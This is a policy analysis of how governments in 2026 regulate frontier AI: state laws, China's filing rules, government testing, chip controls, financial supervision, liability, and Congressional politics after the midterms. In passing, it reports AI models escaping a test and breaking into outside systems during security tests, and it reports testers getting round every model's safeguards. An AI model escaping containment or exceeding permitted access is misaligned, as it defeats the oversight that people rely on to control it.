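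SB 53 is stronger when a company breaks its own promises, because a developer that does not follow its published framework violates the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the state agreed, it could penalise OpenAI without proving that the models were dangerous. This approach could also discourage companies from promising much.

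Supporters see California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets developers design their own precautions while the government checks their claims. It also says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. The state will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the state has received.

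New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An office that can revise its rules can keep up with new evidence more easily than a legislature. Fees on developers will pay for the office, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

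Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this requirement was dropped in California and New York. Independent audits address the main weakness of self-reporting, though auditors may be reluctant to criticise the developers that pay them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative Washington think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

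None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, finds that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit this requirement. Congress could override the state laws.

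### China's filing rules

China comes closest to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the rule covers most chatbots. The regulator can order a company to correct or suspend its service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

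The tests focus on what a chatbot says. The technical standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. The standard was not designed to measure how well a model finds software flaws, so a model that is very good at finding them could still pass.

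China's filing rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, such as those used only for internal research. Once a company publishes a model's weights, foreign users can run it without the filters used on the Chinese service. The rules therefore give Beijing much more control over what its citizens read than over what a hacker abroad does with a Chinese model.

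New legislation could change this. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, published by the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal testing as well as public release, depending on the text and on whether regulators examine dangerous abilities as closely as they now examine political content.

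### Government testing

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It can examine models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. The agreements are voluntary, like the framework under Trump's June executive order, and CAISI cannot block a release. But its findings can influence officials who can block one. In the dispute over Fable, for example, the head of the export-control bureau cited CAISI's work.

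Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but a leading developer spends far more. The UK institute also relies on companies' cooperation, because no law gives it a right to see their models or delay their release.

The institute's tests can still make models safer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested. But it needed more than seven hours of expert work to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Developers can fix such weaknesses if they learn of them before release, and governments that learn of them can warn hospitals or banks,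 even if they cannot stop the model.

Voluntary access works best when the developer expects its model to pass. A company that suspects a model will fail could give testers an earlier version or too little time, and it would face no legal penalty. Tests before release come too late for models that developers already use internally. Testers also need secure facilities, because OpenAI and Anthropic models have broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

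### Export controls on chips

Chip export controls aim to slow a rival's AI development, regardless of what its models can do. They require a licence to sell chips above certain performance limits to China and some other countries, and they restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Deliberate violations can lead to prison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handled the June shutdown, administers the controls.

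The policy has changed often, and not always in the same direction:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on chip sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China |
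| May 2025 | It withdraws Biden's worldwide limits before companies have to comply |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share |

Each change had a rationale, but together they make the controls hard to plan for. A Chinese company that cannot tell which chips it will be able to buy next year has good reason to stockpile American ones and invest in Chinese alternatives. Taking a share of the revenue also gives the government a financial interest in sales it once considered a security risk. The presidents' talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not resolve the dispute over chips.

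Enforcement is difficult because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. The bureau had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 for controlling all kinds of sensitive exports. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

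Some evidence suggests the controls hurt Chinese developers. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek then trained a strong model on about 2,000 of the slower Nvidia chips that were legal until October 2023. The House chairmen's finding that Chinese models had nearly caught up in some areas suggests the controls did not preserve a large lead. They may still have kept the gap from closing sooner, but nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips.

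Export controls on chips benefit safety indirectly. If they gave American developers an extra six months, the developers could use the time to test their models or to build stronger ones even faster. Only the testing would reduce the danger from American models. The controls also don't affect the chips that Chinese companies already have.

### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors have long looked for failures that spread. They can make a bank hold more capital, test its ability to recover from a cyberattack, and limit its use of technology it does not understand. These powers apply whether a bank's problem comes from a language model or a spreadsheet. In the Bank of England's scenario of an AI crash, for example, earlier stress tests were the main reason to expect British banks to survive.

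Supervisors have less power over the companies that banks depend on. The EU has gone furthest, with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 critical technology providers under it, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies and demand information. A company that refuses risks daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for as long as six months.

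As a last resort, supervisors can make banks stop using a provider. This is hard to do if many banks rely on the same provider, because making them all leave at once could cause the outage that supervisors want to prevent. The threat is more credible if banks have already practised moving to another provider, which supervisors can require in advance.

Under a similar British law from 2023, the Treasury decides which companies are critical. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet named any. American bank regulators can examine some companies that provide services to banks.

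These regimes mostly do not cover frontier developers. The EU's first list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A supervisor can ask how a bank would cope if Anthropic withdrew a model, but it cannot make Anthropic give the bank three months' notice. When the Commerce Department had Fable switched off in June, a bank that relied on it would have needed a substitute that evening.

The Financial Stability Board has drafted sound practices for how financial institutions should use AI. Such standards can help supervisors in different countries ask banks the same questions. But the Board cannot enforce them, and each country decides whether to adopt them.

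### Liability, insurance and a tax on risk

The instruments described so far require an official to decide what a company should do. Liability, insurance and taxes would leave that decision to the company but make it pay for more of the harm it might cause. This would directly address the externality that leads developers to invest too little in safety. For systemic AI risks, these instruments are mostly proposals.

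Liability law already covers some accidents. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover injuries, private property and personal data, but not a business's lost income, so shops could not use them to claim for lost sales if a faulty model stopped card payments for a week. The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

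American courts mostly apply older rules case by case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage user. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling. Courts would have even more difficulty with a systemic failure, because they would have to trace the harm through several companies' software and decide how much each company should pay.

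Even clear liability law cannot make a bankrupt developer pay for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would guarantee some compensation and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. American nuclear operators must buy private cover, and they share the cost of larger accidents. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial interest in one another's safety. But insurers are wary of risks they cannot price, and since January 2026 standard American policy forms have let them exclude generative AI claims from general business cover.

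A tax could address losses too large for a developer or insurer to pay. In the earlier hypothetical example, a $1,000 billion failure has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year. A developer worth $100 billion bears only $0.5 billion of the $5 billion expected loss, so it won't spend $2 billion to halve the risk. Suppose the government charges it a tax equal to the other $4.5 billion. Halving the risk would then save it $0.25 billion in expected losses and $2.25 billion in tax. The total saving of $2.5 billion exceeds the cost, so the developer would pay for the protection without being ordered to.

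The tax is hard to set because it depends on the same uncertain probability as a ceiling on risk. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the tax would be two and a half times too high and would lead the developer to buy protection that is not worth its cost. Companies would also dispute every estimate. A simpler tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would charge a careful laboratory as much as a reckless one. Liability does not require predicting the risk, but companies pay only after the harm, when they may have no money left.

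### Which harms the instruments reach

The table matches existing instruments to the harms that economists and security analysts describe. It lists an instrument beside a harm if the instrument can reduce at least part of that harm, even if there are too few staff to use it fully.

| Harm | Instruments that help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with a released model | EU AI Act, state laws, government testing | Attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards |
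| Help with biological weapons | EU AI Act, state laws, government testing | Testers in Britain and the US cannot block a release |
| Models escaping during internal tests | California's reports on internal use; possibly the EU AI Act | Research exemptions and narrow definitions of an incident |
| Many banks failing through shared technology | Financial supervision | Most frontier developers are outside it |
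| A collapse in AI investment | Bank capital rules and stress tests | Investment funds and private lenders hold much of the risk |
| A race between countries | Chip export controls | They slow the rival, not the leader |
| Job losses | None of these | Support depends on ordinary welfare and employment policy |

Governments cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The European Commission can order a developer to stop distributing one in Europe, and Chinese regulators can close a public chatbot, but neither can delete the copies on private computers. Governments can only act before a model is released or strengthen the systems attackers might target.

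Governments also have little control over models that developers keep for themselves. California receives summaries of the risks, but companies do not need its approval for what they do with these models. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold back the systems that worry their employees, as some of those employees want, they will have fewer legal duties for those systems than for the weaker ones they sell.

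Young workers who miss out on a first job have no claim under these laws. An employer that stops hiring graduates because a model does their work breaks no safety rule, and neither does the model's developer. Unemployment benefits often do little for people who have never had a job.

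## Whether governments have the will to act

Speeches about the dangers of AI are easy to give, so they are weak evidence that a government will act. Better evidence would be binding laws, funding, skilled staff, and a willingness to accept setbacks that voters or investors will notice, such as a delayed product or a fall in share prices. The United States, the European Union and Britain have each done some of this, but not all.

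### American policy from 2023 to early 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and did not let officials block a model's release. A new president can cancel an executive order at once, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

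Congress did little to fill the gap. In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer called for $32 billion of emergency spending on AI over three years (Jalonick, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, 2024). Most of the money was for research and innovation, and Congress never provided it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted AI law by February 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2, so Congress can legislate on AI when its members agree about the harm.

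The states moved faster, and the White House tried to stop them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have banned most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the push for the ban, said afterwards that the idea was "not at all dead", according to Built In.

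In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered too burdensome. Schmidt notes in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that the order came weeks before several major state laws took effect. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so California's law on frontier models took effect in January as planned. The administration was clearly willing to act on AI in 2025, but mostly to prevent rules.

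The US government's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. By June they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the government was willing to accept visible downsides, at least for 18 days.

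### The plans before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These are the main proposals on frontier models:

| Proposal in 2026 | Sponsors | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Published safety plans; fines of up to $1 million a day | Draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
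| FRONTIER Act (July) | Obernolte and Trahan | Independent audits; emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut down their models; Homeland Security can order them to | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft (September) | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks; power to block a release | In negotiation, without a published text |
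| House outline (November) | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Federal safety rules that keep stronger state laws | Outline only |

The June draft met opposition over preemption. For three years, it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though not laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety campaign group, had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

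Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not add their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. That would still displace much of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but states could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objects to the preemption and complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

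There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A developer that sells one model nationwide cannot easily build fifty versions of it, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone. The case against a single rule is that Congress seldom updates its laws, so a weak federal standard could block better state ones for years. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, compulsory independent audits, and safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

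The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, its release or even its use inside the company, if he found in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless he made a fresh finding. The developer could get a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The Act would limit officials as well as companies, because no other part of the federal government could restrict a model on these grounds.

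The Act's audits would apply to companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The June draft had counted only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which could have missed a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

The Senate draft would go further in one respect by letting the government block a model before its release. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state laws. In mid-September, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

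### Why no bill had passed by the midterms

The most powerful opponents of new rules said that the danger was exaggerated. Trump called it a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, largely controls which bills it votes on. He said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

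Republicans who wanted a law disagreed about its form. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Senator John Kennedy proposed a shutdown switch that companies would control, because he thought anything larger "would be impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Democrats were also divided. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that Cruz leads, opposed letting a weak federal standard preempt state laws and was not part of his negotiations with Thune and Klobuchar.

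AI also competed with other business for Congress's attention. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the next recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. That same week, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch, according to several of them.

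### What the election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models.

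Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to start again. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can also veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. On Hashim's numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to do that, so a strong law probably needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat could persuade him to sign one, but admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

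Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats will lead the committees from January and will be able to issue subpoenas, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). They could demand, for example, the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish, though the administration could resist in court. Five Democratic senators had already pressed the administration in August to explain its unpredictable treatment of new models (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

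A new majority can also fail to use its power. After 2016, Congress debated social media for years without passing meaningful rules and left most of the regulating to judges and juries. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, fears the same could happen with AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

### What voters want, and how much they care

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest development even with fewer rules. The wording probably raised support for rules, because data security appeals to people who have never worried about a catastrophe, and the question did not mention China or the consequences of delay.

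The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The question measures general unease, which might be about anything from cheating in schools to extinction. Both polls also predate the incidents of 2026.

Voters can support AI rules without choosing a candidate because of them. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails in the midterms, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes part of the Democratic victory to anxiety about AI and technology. But Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue, and Hashim, who wants strong regulation, does not believe it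 decided many votes outside certain local contests. High prices and the conflict with Iran also hurt Republicans.

AI did matter in votes on data centres. Voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America, and Texas elected a governor who had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Voters were therefore willing to accept a visible economic cost. But people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water use without having a view on how the government should test frontier models, and a developer blocked in one place can build in another.

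### Campaign money and warnings from inside the companies

Both sides of the AI debate paid for campaigns through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports safeguards.

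According to Hashim, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in the general election, in South Carolina, while groups on the other side did well. He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. But one race in a landslide is little evidence of what the money can do. The money may have had more effect before the election, if it discouraged members from supporting a bill.

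Safety campaigners have also influenced Congress, though not always in ways that helped it act faster. ARI's advertisements against preemption put pressure on Trahan, who was trying to pass the most comprehensive safety bill in the House. The campaigners were right to do this if the states' laws prove stronger than anything Congress would have passed, but they may regret it if a large developer causes a disaster in a state without such a law.

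Warnings from AI companies' own staff got a faster response. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said he left partly because AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity this decade. AI shares fell worldwide the following Monday after heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Two days later, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick way for them to do it.

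A warning from a researcher who resigns is more credible than a company's press release, because the researcher usually gives up a large salary. It is good evidence of what people in the company believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, since colleagues who have seen the same models chose to stay.

### Delay in Europe and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before any AI disaster, and it is stricter than any law in America. That year Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission proposed delays that November, and the EU adopted them in July 2026.

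The Commission's reasons were practical as well as political, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were unfinished. A rule that businesses do not know how to obey can do harm without making anyone safer. But the EU could have put more money and people into finishing the standards sooner. It also withdrew its proposal on AI liability, which did not depend on those standards.

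The EU postponed rules that apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, but kept its powers over frontier developers, most of which are American. A government finds it easier to regulate strictly when foreign companies bear most of the cost. Even so, the Commission has not yet shown that it will use these powers to fine a frontier developer or withdraw its model.

Britain has funded AI testing but avoided binding law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not published a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and to avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Meanwhile, the government funded one of the world's best teams of AI testers, but the team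 still needs the companies' permission to access their models.

### Lack of will or honest disagreement

Officials who believe AI is dangerous but refuse to pay for protection lack the will to act. Others doubt the danger or think losing a race to China would be worse, and given those beliefs, inaction may be the right policy. Both groups vote against a moratorium, but they should differ in their support for cheap measures that would be useful even if the worst forecasts were wrong, and in how they respond to new evidence.

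New evidence has changed some minds. The White House took AI hacking seriously after Mythos Preview showed what a model could do. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. That same week, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the escape as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As recently as March, a Senate subcommittee called its hearing on AI safety "Less Hype, More Help" and concentrated on health care and manufacturing, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. The change suggests that much of the earlier opposition was sincere.

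Staffing is harder to explain by doubts about extinction. People who dismiss that risk can still want the government to know which models can hack a bank, and testers cost little by federal standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under one plan for compulsory tests before release, developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the government had enough testers to finish on time.

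Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 20 frontier models a year and a team of ten needs six weeks to test each one. One team could test eight models a year, and the other 12 would go on sale untested. Three teams could test all 20 and would cost $12 million a year, at $400,000 a person. The June draft would have let the federal testing centre pay experts more than normal government salaries, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. The summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention a similar provision.

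CSIS found that the strictest state AI bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. Legislators may have been afraid to impose real costs, or they may have doubted that the stricter rules would work.

Trump denies that AI needs new guardrails but boasts of "tremendous" power over AI companies, and his administration has used that power. He seems less opposed to controlling AI than to legal rules for how he does it. He might therefore object more to the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders than to its duties for developers.

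Disagreement about the risk largely explains why Congress has not slowed AI down, but not why it has spent so little on measuring that risk. Almost nobody objects to federal testers in principle, so their 2027 budget will be a fairly good test of whether Congress is willing to act. Measures with a visible cost will be harder for Congress to accept. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, and Democrats who vote for strict rules may have to defend those rules while share prices are falling again.

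### Whether it takes a disaster

The 2008 financial crisis shows how a disaster can create the will to regulate. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led a US financial regulator, asked whether the government should oversee privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. In 2008 the contracts spread losses among banks and insurers. Twenty-two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which required companies to trade many derivatives through supervised clearing houses.

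Even then, the Senate passed it by only 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour, and some of the political will behind it later faded. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets and had benefited from the change, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure.

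AI policy has followed part of this pattern. The July escape did little lasting damage, and within days members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, links the Kill Switch Act directly to the incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had spent seven weeks revising it, so it was not a panic bill. Having a text ready when the incident drew attention was still not enough to pass a law before the election.

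The EU passed its AI Act without a disaster, so governments do not always need one before they act. Waiting for one is also riskier with AI than it was with banks. After 2008, governments could lend to the surviving banks, and they had almost two years to write new rules while the economy recovered. They would probably have time to do the same after a crash in AI investment. But if an open-weight model helped someone make a biological weapon, copies of the model would still be on thousands of computers while Congress debated.
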